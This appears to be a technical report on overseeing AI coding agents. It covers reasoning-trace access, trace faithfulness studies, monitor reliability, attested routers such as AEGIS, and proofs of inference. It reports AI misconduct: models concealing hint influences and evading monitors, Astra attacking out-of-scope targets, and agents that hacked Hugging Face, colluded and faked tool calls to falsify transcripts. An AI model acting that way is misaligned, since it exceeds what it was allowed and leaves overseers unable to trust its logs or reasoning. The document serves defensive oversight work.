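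With the main closed models, the operator can't confirm any of the first three. Experiments show that the fourth is often false even when the others hold, and how often depends on the model. A trace is worth reading because it can reveal misconduct that the agent's actions alone would not, but a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence that an action is safe.

### What each provider returns

No setting in Anthropic's service returns the model's raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, the customer gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on Opus 4.7 and newer models. Each block of reasoning also comes with a "signature" that contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. Anthropic sometimes withholds part of the reasoning for safety reasons and returns only an encrypted block in its place.

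Some of the readable text may not be reasoning. Several recent Claude models write progress notes between tool calls for the person watching the agent. When the operator turns on summaries, these notes look the same as summaries of reasoning.

Google uses a similar format. *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, describes an encrypted signature that is always present and a summary that the customer must turn on. Some reasoning, such as reasoning about images, may have no text summary.

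OpenAI customers can request an encrypted copy of the reasoning and send it back in later turns. Readable summaries are also available only on request, according to a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Does the responses API need reasoning summary from previous calls?* Another thread, *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, quotes a specification with a separate field for unencrypted text from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model.

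| Model from | Readable reasoning | Encrypted copy | Who can check that the model wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (closed models) | A summary, on request | On request | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | A summary, which is off by default on newer models | Always | Anthropic, when the harness sends it back |
| Google | A summary, if turned on | Always | Google, when the harness sends it back |
| An outside host running open weights | The full text, if the host passes it on | Usually none | No one for certain, though the operator can test the text against the weights |

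With Anthropic's models, the visible reasoning trace is a summary that the named model didn't write, even when everyone involved is honest. The summary is incomplete by design, and although Anthropic says it keeps the key ideas, the operator can't compare it with the original.

An open-weight model gives the operator much more to read. An operator who runs the model gets the complete trace directly from the machine, whereas a rented host could shorten the trace or make one up. The scoring test described earlier would probably detect a trace from a very different model but could easily miss a few deleted sentences.

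### What a signature proves

When the harness sends a block of reasoning back with its next request, Anthropic uses the signature to check that Claude wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, on several recent models it also checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages have not changed since the model wrote the block. If they have, the service returns an error or, if the customer has chosen this option, removes the affected reasoning and continues. This second check applies to all accounts using Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

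Anthropic added this check to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's output without permission. Users had been editing earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning. The check does little to protect operators from routers. Only Anthropic can decrypt the signature, so the operator can't use it to check a summary.

A dishonest router could show the operator a false summary and return the original block to Anthropic with a valid signature. It could also change the tool call without failing the check, because the call comes after the reasoning and, as Anthropic describes the check, a block's signature covers only what came before the block. Later blocks would be tied to a history that includes the altered call, so they would pass the check as long as that history stayed the same.

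The check might expose a router that adds a hidden instruction to some requests but not others, because the history would change and Anthropic would return an error. A router could avoid exposure by adding the instruction to every request or by hiding the error from the operator.

The check also makes it harder to remove malicious text from a session. If the harness deletes a web page that contained a prompt injection, every later block of reasoning fails the check. This is inconvenient but probably safer, because the model wrote those blocks after reading the page and the operator can't inspect them for the attacker's influence. On models without the check, a harness could delete the page and still send back encrypted reasoning that the page had influenced.

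Encrypted reasoning can also contain private information, such as a leaked password, that an operator would not find by searching old logs. To limit this risk, Anthropic lets only the original account, or one linked to it, use blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It drops blocks from other accounts without returning an error, so an agent could lose its earlier reasoning if its router spreads requests over unlinked accounts.

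Google enforces the return of signatures more strictly with Gemini 3 than with earlier models, according to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*. Google's *Thought Signatures* warns that a request will fail if the harness omits a signature during tool use. *Thought Signatures Implementation for Gemini 3 Models*, a note in the Zed editor's source code, describes tool calls routed through OpenRouter and GitHub Copilot that failed because the signature was missing. Helix (2026), a software vendor, found the same fault in proxies that use OpenAI's message format, and fixed it in its own product by storing the signatures. A missing-signature error is therefore more likely to be a compatibility problem than a sign of tampering.

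### Earlier reasoning after a change of model

A session that moves to another company's model loses its encrypted reasoning, because the new company can't decrypt it. The new model still gets the earlier messages, tool calls and results. It gets a summary of the reasoning only if the harness or router adds one as ordinary text.

Switching between two models from the same company can have the same effect. Only Mythos 5.2 can read reasoning from Fable 5.2, so when Fable 5.2 falls back to Opus 4.8 on a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 continues without Fable's earlier reasoning. Switching from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.2 can preserve the reasoning, because Fable 5.2 can read reasoning blocks from many other Claude models. Anthropic deliberately restricts transfers from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

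The operator may not notice the loss. Anthropic drops blocks that the new model can't read, and its response lists the dropped blocks only if the request includes a particular beta setting. Google tells developers to keep sending the old blocks and says its "backend manages compatibility", but this doesn't make clear how much of them the new model can read.

Losing earlier reasoning when an agent switches models could affect security. Suppose the main model reads a suspicious instruction in a bug report at step 12 and concludes that it should ignore the instruction. If the fallback model takes over at step 13, it gets the bug report but not that conclusion, so it has to recognise the danger again. Losing this reasoning may also make the agent less capable, since OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* recommends giving models their earlier reasoning for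 best results. A harness could record important decisions in plain text, which any model can read, but an attacker could try to influence those notes too.

### Testing whether a trace reflects the real cause

To test faithfulness, researchers plant something that influences a model's answer and check whether the trace mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) did this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the trace acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). In another experiment, training made the models exploit hints more often to earn rewards, but their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

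Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, for example, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the suggested answer, then calculated

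faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

Young excluded one hint, which only reordered the options, from this calculation. The other five hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't clearly more faithful.

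How easily hints sway the model also matters to an operator. The last column of the table multiplies the share of answers that changed by the share of those changes that Claude judged to be unacknowledged in the trace. The result is approximate because the first column includes the reordering hint.

| Model | Answers changed by hints | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method | Changed without acknowledgement |
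|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 56.3% | 66.5% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% | 98.9% | 14% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% | 37.1% | 14% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3% | 56.9% | 80.2% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% | 94.8% | 10% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 24.9% | 60.9% | 67.4% | 10% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 34.0% | 81.0% | 71.9% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% | 91.2% | 5% |

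Seed-1.6-Flash has by far the lowest faithfulness rate, but hints influence Qwen3.5-27B's answers about twice as often. The two models therefore give a similar share of answers that were influenced by a hint the model didn't acknowledge.

The results depend heavily on the judging method. The second method first searched each trace for words associated with the hint and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and for Qwen3.5-27B it would reduce the last column from 14% to about 0.5%. Claude applied a stricter test, whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor but gives an unrelated argument for the professor's answer could pass the word search and fail the stricter test. A monitor looking for suspicious influences might need only the mention, so the stricter figures may understate how useful traces are.

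Young reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double Anthropic's 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, and the two studies' judges used different criteria. Young reached R1 through OpenRouter and acknowledges that the model may have changed since the earlier study, so even researchers can be unsure which version they reached through a router.

Traces mentioned some influences much more often than others. Claude judged that they mentioned 79.4% of influential hints that claimed unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% of those that cited a professor and 35.5% of those that cited an earlier answer. A few of the changed answers may have been random, which would make these rates too low. But the reordering hint changed only 186 answers, compared with 650 for the earlier-answer hint. Even if 186 of the 650 were random and none of those traces mentioned the hint, the rate for the rest would be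 only about 50%.

Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is a problem for the coding agent because a malicious comment in a bug report can look helpful. If a supposed maintainer recommends a package, the model may install it and give only a technical reason.

These experiments used short questions with known answers, and results may differ for an agent's long tasks. A model can follow a hint about a multiple-choice question without writing any intermediate steps. It may need to write out more of its reasoning to plan a complicated change to a program, which would give a monitor more reasoning to check.

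The final answer alone is much less informative than the reasoning trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers influenced by hints, from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it did so in neither. An operator who switches from an open-weight model with a full trace to a closed model that returns only answers could lose most of these warnings. A provider's summary of the reasoning might preserve some of them, but neither this study nor Young's tested that.

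### GPT-6 Astra's less informative reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged that day, in its *Safety overview* (2026), that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can work out what a model did from its trace or other records. It is a looser standard than faithfulness, because a trace can leave out some causes of a model's actions and still reveal misconduct.

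OpenAI said its findings came largely from adversarial tests, such as those where it told the model to evade monitoring. This understates the problem, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a decline in ordinary tests without such instructions.

In the ordinary tests, Astra performed a task and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what it had done. Some questions were about whether a planted hint had affected the answer, others about which steps Astra had taken or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The monitor saw the trace, the actions or both. OpenAI scored it with

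g-mean² = share of positive cases caught × share of negative cases cleared.

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

At most trace lengths, the monitor did worse with Astra's traces than with Sol's. It also did worse on Astra when it saw both the trace and the actions, but better when it saw only the actions. Most of the decline came from Astra's shorter traces, some of them empty, and the gap narrowed when its traces were longer. On some health questions, however, even long traces gave a seemingly independent reason for an answer that the planted information had influenced.

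Traces tend to get longer at higher reasoning-effort settings, so an operator who lowers the setting to save money may make the agent harder to monitor. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that suggest the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI's monitors can read full traces, while its customers see at most a summary. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 when testing Astra for deception. An operator moving from Sol to Astra would find it even harder to measure the change.

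### Why replacing the model upsets a monitor

Many operators use another model or a simple program to read traces and raise alarms. They can measure how often this monitor misses misconduct or raises a false alarm, but those rates apply to the model whose traces they tested.

The format of the reasoning trace can change even if the operator stays with one developer. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. Moving from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 changes the default from a summary to an empty field. A monitor that treats an empty trace as evidence that nothing is wrong would then approve everything. The harness should report a missing trace as missing and rely on its other checks.

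A monitor can also make different mistakes with two models that do the same thing. In OpenAI's tests with impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as normal code organisation, which made its cheating easier to miss, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way round the rules. But Sol's honest runs included temporary hacks and other suspicious-looking steps, so the monitor raised more false alarms on those runs.

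Suppose a monitor catches an outside influence whenever the trace acknowledges it. Young's results suggest that switching from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to Seed-1.6-Flash would raise the share of influences the same monitor misses from about 10% to 60%.

Training can also affect a model's traces. If it penalises reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, but Astra still became less monitorable, and OpenAI is investigating why. Operators rarely know whether most other models were trained under such pressure, and even confirmation that a model wasn't would not show that its traces are reliable.

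A new model may also do more of its reasoning outside the visible text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped architecture, which repeats some of the model's internal computation before it writes each token. OpenAI is quite confident that this architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its own reasoning text. The experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. An operator who regularly moves to the newest model could end up with such a model.

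An operator can measure some of the change. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) present a prompt that any capable model can use to rate a trace's legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the trace, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They found high monitorability in several leading models, but they warn that the method doesn't replace tests against models that deliberately hide their reasoning. An operator could run the same prompt on traces from the old and new models, though with a closed model it would rate only the summary.

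The operator can test the monitor directly by planting harmless examples of misconduct in the new agent's tasks. Suppose the monitor used to catch 90% of such examples, and the operator decides to investigate if it catches 23 or fewer out of 30. A fall to 60% would trigger an investigation about 98% of the time, but a fall to 80% would do so only 39% of the time. A test this small can therefore detect a large decline but could easily miss a moderate one.

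### Reading traces alongside actions

Despite these problems, traces have exposed misconduct that would be hard to recognise from actions alone. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment. It often asked the user for permission first but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its raw reasoning showed it had recognised the messages as automated. Without the trace, an investigator might think Astra had mistaken the messages for approval.

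According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says monitoring has also helped it reduce misaligned behaviour in its models. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called the method valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's tests of Astra support both descriptions, because monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions.

An action log is usually enough to catch an obviously destructive command. It is less useful when an agent deliberately does poor work, since this can look like an honest mistake. The reasoning trace may show whether it was deliberate. The log's advantage is that the operator's harness can record what it ran without relying on the provider.

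Suppose a trace monitor catches 60% of harmful actions and an action monitor catches 70%. If they make mistakes independently, at least one will catch the action 88% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.60)(1 − 0.70) = 88%.

The real figure would probably be lower, because an action that looks normal may come with reasoning that looks normal too. False alarms also add up, so if the two monitors wrongly flag 2% and 3% of harmless actions, together they could flag nearly 5%.

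A suspicious trace is a good reason to stop a command that otherwise looks harmless. But the operator shouldn't allow a command that the action monitor has flagged just because the trace is reassuring, since the model may have left out the real cause of the command, and a router can rewrite an explanation to match an altered command.

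## Proving which code and model handled a request

AEGIS, a router design from June 2026, lets only a small program handle the agent's messages, so the rest of the router can't read the commands in them and therefore can't rewrite them. The operator can verify which program it is before sending anything. This check already works with little delay. Other methods try to prove which model produced an answer, but they either work only on special hardware or are too slow for most agents.

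### How AEGIS handles a request

AEGIS relies on an enclave, a protected area of a computer that the machine's other software, including its operating system, can't read or change. When a program starts in an enclave, the platform computes a measurement, a hash of the loaded program. It then issues an attestation, a signed statement containing the measurement. The signature traces back to the company that makes the platform, so the operator can check what is running on someone else's machine.

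*The Proxy Knows Too Much* presents AEGIS, which puts only the message-handling code in the enclave. The router's owner keeps control of the rest, including customer logins, the choice of provider account and billing.

Before using the router, the operator or their coding agent reads the enclave's source code, builds it and checks that the result has the published measurement. The router's owner signs each release and records it in a public log, which makes it hard to give one customer a different program from everyone else's. A request from the coding agent then goes through these steps:

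1. The harness passes the request to a small program on the programmer's own machine, called a sidecar. The sidecar holds the request back and sends the enclave a fresh random number.
2. The enclave returns an attestation with its measurement, the random number and a fingerprint of the certificate for this connection. If any of these is wrong, the sidecar sends nothing.
3. The sidecar encrypts the request for that enclave. The router's machine carries it but sees only encrypted data.
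4. The enclave gives the customer's router credential to the router's machine, which picks a provider and an account and returns the account's key. The enclave takes the provider's address from its own fixed list, so the router's owner can't redirect the request to another server.
5. The enclave forwards the body of the request unchanged and returns each piece of the answer unchanged as it arrives.
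6. The enclave reports the token counts, status and response time to the router's machine.

The random number stops the router's owner from reusing an old attestation, and the certificate fingerprint stops them from presenting a genuine enclave's attestation for a different connection.

Several companies already sell access to routers with attestation, but their customers check the attestation only after sending the request, so a router that fails the check may already have the secrets. AEGIS also protects answers that arrive in pieces. An agent may act on a tool call before the rest of the answer arrives, so a signature at the end could come too late.

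### Results and cost

The researchers tried the four router attacks described earlier: rewriting commands, swapping packages, doing so only under certain conditions, and copying secrets. All four worked on an ordinary router and none worked on AEGIS. Each attack requires readable text, and the tests confirmed that the router's machine never had any. A recording of its network traffic during a live answer contained neither the prompt nor the response in readable form. The results therefore aren't success rates like those in the earlier experiments.

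AEGIS is therefore a much stronger defence than a list of approved addresses and packages, which an attacker can study and get around. It would also stop the router from changing the cheap reviewing model's verdict in the coding-agent example.

The relay has 851 lines of code, few enough for a customer to read. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the closest open-source alternative has 10,434. The 851-line count excludes the enclave toolkit, the base system and the software that builds the program, all of which customers also have to trust.

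In a small trial, the researchers planted ten separate faults in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight, Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. Finding all ten is still consistent with a true detection rate of only about 70%, and a malicious author would try to hide a fault better than the researchers did. The trial suggests that a coding agent can help with the audit but shouldn't be the only reviewer.

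AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay without an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a 1-megabyte request, which matters a little more for coding agents because they keep resending a long context. Fifty such requests would add 2.6 seconds to a session, far less than the time the model takes to answer them.

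### What AEGIS doesn't protect

AEGIS assumes that the provider and the model are trustworthy. A provider can still read the request, keep it or answer with a cheaper model, and if the model issues a harmful command, the enclave delivers it unchanged. The protection also ends at the next company in the chain, which may be another router, as with OpenRouter, one of the three services tested. Extending the protection past OpenRouter would require an enclave there too, which the researchers leave to future work.

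The router's owner still chooses the provider account. An owner who uses a stolen key could expose the session to whoever controls that account, as in the leaked-key experiment described earlier. The owner can also refuse service or falsify the usage records. If someone changes the harness's endpoint setting so that requests bypass the sidecar, nothing checks the attestation.

The router's machine can still see the size and timing of each piece of an encrypted answer. Earlier research recovered the lengths of successive tokens from such data and used them to reconstruct text. A router's owner is well placed to do the same, because every connection passes through their machine and they can generate answers to train on. Padding each piece to a standard size would hide the sizes, but AEGIS doesn't do this yet.

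### Attacks on enclaves

AEGIS also leaves out side channels, which are indirect signs, such as timing or power use, that reveal a secret, and physical attacks on the machine. Both are real risks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two physical attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker puts a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots.

Both attacks exploit a weakness in current enclaves, which always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. A TEE.fail attacker watches these values for patterns that reveal secrets, while a Battering RAM attacker makes several addresses point to the same physical memory. Fixing the weakness requires new hardware.

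An attacker needs access to the machine for this, which is difficult in a guarded data centre but easy for a router's owner with a server in their own office. The customer may not know where the machine is. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that many attestations don't identify the cloud company running the machine, even though the customer has to trust that company. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show which data centre the machine is in.

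*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using only software to extract the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Someone with that seed could probably forge an attestation for a program that isn't running in an enclave. A customer's sidecar would receive the expected measurement and send the request to the attacker in readable form.

These attacks target Intel and AMD technology, whereas the AEGIS prototype uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Nitro makes physical attacks by the router's owner much less likely, because the machine is in Amazon's data centre. But the customer has to trust Amazon, which supplies the enclave, signs the attestation and runs the data centre.

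### Signed answers and attested models

The simplest alternative is for the provider to sign each answer. The provider publishes a verification key, and the harness rejects any answer whose signature doesn't match. Signing takes very little computation, and a router couldn't forge the signature. But the signature should cover the request as well as the answer, or the router could change the request or reuse an answer from a different request. Signing also doesn't stop the router from reading the request or the answer.

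Even with a signed receipt, the customer still has to trust the provider. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that the receipt is only a statement by the party that might be cheating. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model can sign that model's answer too.

Large providers don't appear to sign answers in a form customers can check. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) acknowledged that users can't verify which model answered them. The signatures on Claude's encrypted reasoning don't let users verify this either, since only Anthropic can check them.

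A host can instead run the entire model in attested hardware. Apple does this with Private Cloud Compute, and Tinfoil and Edgeless Systems sell similar services. As with AEGIS, the customer checks the attestation before sending a prompt. Because the enclave also contains the model, this can prevent the host from reading the prompt or changing the model unnoticed, if the measurement covers the weights.

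An operator who uses attested models is limited to those the host offers and has to trust all the software that runs them, which is much harder to audit than 851 lines of code. Song adds that the method needs particular graphics processors and doesn't work on Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer that serves its models on those chips would have to move them or wait for new hardware.

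Attesting a model also doesn't protect a request that another machine decrypts before it reaches the model. Phala advertises models running in enclaves, yet it reported the server breach described earlier. It isn't clear whether the affected requests were inside an enclave at the time. An operator should check where requests are decrypted as well as where the model runs.

### Recomputing an answer

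Someone who has the weights can check an answer by running the model again. The main difficulty is that the second answer can differ even if the host honestly ran the same model, because rounding in the calculations can vary with the hardware or with the other requests processed at the same time.

*DiFR* (2025) presents a method that accounts for these differences. In another system, TOPLOC, the host saves hashes of some of the model's internal values, and the checker compares them with values from a rerun. Both methods can check a single answer, unlike the statistical identity tests described earlier. The checker needs a machine that can run the model, but checking a finished answer is usually faster than generating it.

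Song notes that the checker also needs the full prompt and, if the rerun includes random choices, the seed. An operator using an open-weight model could get all of these from a cooperative host. A customer of a closed model can't get the weights, so an outside auditor would have to do the check under an agreement with the developer.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes less computation and doesn't require the customer to hold the weights. The host commits to all the model's internal values, as the provider does with a hidden trace in CoIn, then reveals the values along one path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds. zkLLM, an older system that proves the whole computation, took 388.3 seconds to produce its proof. The newer method checks only a small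 part of the computation, so it could miss a change the host made elsewhere. It also reveals the weights along the path.

### Proving the whole computation

A cryptographic proof can cover the whole computation, and the customer can check it without having the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to specific weights without listing them. With each answer, the provider supplies a proof that the committed model produced that answer from the given prompt.

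Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, builds such a system from a method called sumcheck. It turns claims about the model's calculations into claims about large sums:

Σ g(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = H, where each x is 0 or 1.

Adding up all the terms would take 2ⁿ steps. Instead, the provider sends a polynomial g₁(X), which should be the sum over every variable except the first. The checker confirms that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H and picks a random number r. The provider must then prove that the remaining sum is g₁(r). After n such rounds, the checker has only one value of g left to verify. A provider that sends a false polynomial will almost certainly fail, because two different low-degree polynomials have the same value at only a few points, and Sable chooses r from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities.

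These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *DiFR* cites a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, are much faster. FlashProve comes from Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Sable comes from MoonMath.ai, where Solberg works. The table gives the developers' own measurements.

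| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one graphics processor | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Longest context tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Time relative to running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
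| Time to check | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overhead figures aren't directly comparable because the two teams used different software and hardware as baselines. FlashProve's figure is relative to the time needed to read a text of the same length. Writing text takes longer than reading it, so the overhead would be smaller relative to a normal request with a long answer.

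FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights and can then cover roughly 16 million requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Its researchers proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. They don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the fast code all match, so an operator would rely partly on code nobody has formally verified.

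The 1,024-token limit rules out most coding agents, whose instructions and tool descriptions can easily exceed it. An agent in auto-approve mode would also have run the command long before the proof arrived. Solberg says that FlashProve processes requests in batches of 24. At about 110 tokens per second, a full batch would take almost four minutes.

Sable can handle longer sessions, but a proof for 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds, so proving 50 steps of that length one at a time would take about five and a half hours. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) avoid this repetition by proving an agent's whole transcript at once. They report that proving a real coding-assistant run took 99.74 seconds and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds. Such a proof could help an investigation after the session, but it would come too late to block a command.

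FlashProve and Sable both avoid the rounding problem by proving a version of the model that uses whole numbers, so neither can be added to an ordinary model without changing it. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the most likely token of FlashProve's version at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check. The loss of quality may be small, since Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school maths.

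Sable is also unsuitable for closed models because each proof reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights. FlashProve hides the weights but, by default, proves only one token of the answer. Sable covers every token, the random choices and the point where the answer stops. With FlashProve, someone can cut a reply short and pass it off as complete.

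*IMMACULATE* proposes checking a random sample of requests, which would reduce the computation needed. If a proof takes 72 times as much computation as normal processing, proving 1% of requests would add about 72% to the total. If a provider substitutes another model in 10% of requests and can't predict which ones the customer will check, the chance of catching at least one substitution in 3,000 requests is about 95% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). This is a lot of extra computation for everyday use but could be reasonable for an audit of a sensitive agent.

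### Proofs that allow some errors

Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid whole-number models by proving ordinary computation with a tolerance for rounding. The provider commits to a record of the computation and proves only randomly chosen parts of it. If at least half the computation is wrong, one sample misses the problem with probability at most ½, and 105 samples all miss it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵.

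The method needs this many samples because the provider can secretly make new versions of a false record until one passes. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which leaves a total chance of success of at most

2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹.

The weakness is the default threshold of one half, which would let a provider skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass every time. This may be acceptable for detecting a cheaper model, which normally makes the whole computation wrong. It isn't enough to protect an agent's commands, because changing one package name may take only a few tokens. Song explicitly excludes small changes like this. Lowering the threshold to 10% would multiply the computation needed for proving by about 6.6 and still allow such changes.

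The method is also at an early stage. Producing a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450.2 seconds on a graphics processor. FlashProve and Sable have been shown to work on much larger models, but neither is ready for routine use yet. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor other laboratories currently plan to deploy FlashProve.

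### Identity and safety

If providers did publish commitments to their weights, replacing a model would be easier to manage. The operator could test a model, record its commitment and later check that the same weights were in use. A developer who changed the weights under the same name would need a new commitment, and the operator would know to repeat the tests. But the commitment might not cover every component around the model. Song's system, for example, leaves out separate safety classifiers and models that summarise reasoning, so changes to these could still go unnoticed.

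Attestations and proofs can show the operator exactly which code or weights ran, but deciding whether to trust them takes other evidence, including good tests. A model with a backdoor can have a valid commitment, and its proof remains valid when the trigger appears and the model issues the attacker's command. A proof also remains valid when a sound model obeys a malicious web page. An attested router can run a harmful program if reviewers missed the fault in its source code.

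## What an audit of an agent with several models requires

An audit compares claims about an agent with records and tests. When an operator rents the agent's models, other companies hold many of the records, but only the operator can test the whole agent. An investigation in August 2026 shows how much material auditors need to explain what an agent did and how much they may still be unable to verify.

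### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they received and found.

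They spent six days at OpenAI, where they received about 1,300 agent transcripts with the full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free model access to analyse the data.

From these records they concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasoning showed that the agents knew the attack was outside their task and that their main goal was to learn how the test would score them.

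The investigators couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers. They therefore couldn't repeat the tasks under other conditions to see what would have prevented the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

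The investigators had to check that the records were complete. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search, and the investigators substantially revised their report. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Even if they had found a transcript for all 100, about 3% of the relevant messages could still have come from agents whose transcripts were missing, and the check couldn't detect agents that never posted a message.

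A company can also overlook records when it investigates itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found that its models had hacked three companies. It later discovered that the review had missed some sessions, which led it to find a fourth incident.

In at least 96 of the OpenAI transcripts, about 7%, the agent had also faked a tool call, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. One recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they couldn't rule out subtler fakes. An agent could also falsify an operator's action log if it can interfere with the software that writes the log. The operator should therefore record commands, file changes and network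 connections from outside the environment where the agent runs.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time. In one case, it described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators never caught it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. An operator who uses a model to review logs could reduce this risk by choosing one from a different developer and having a person check some of the sessions it cleared.

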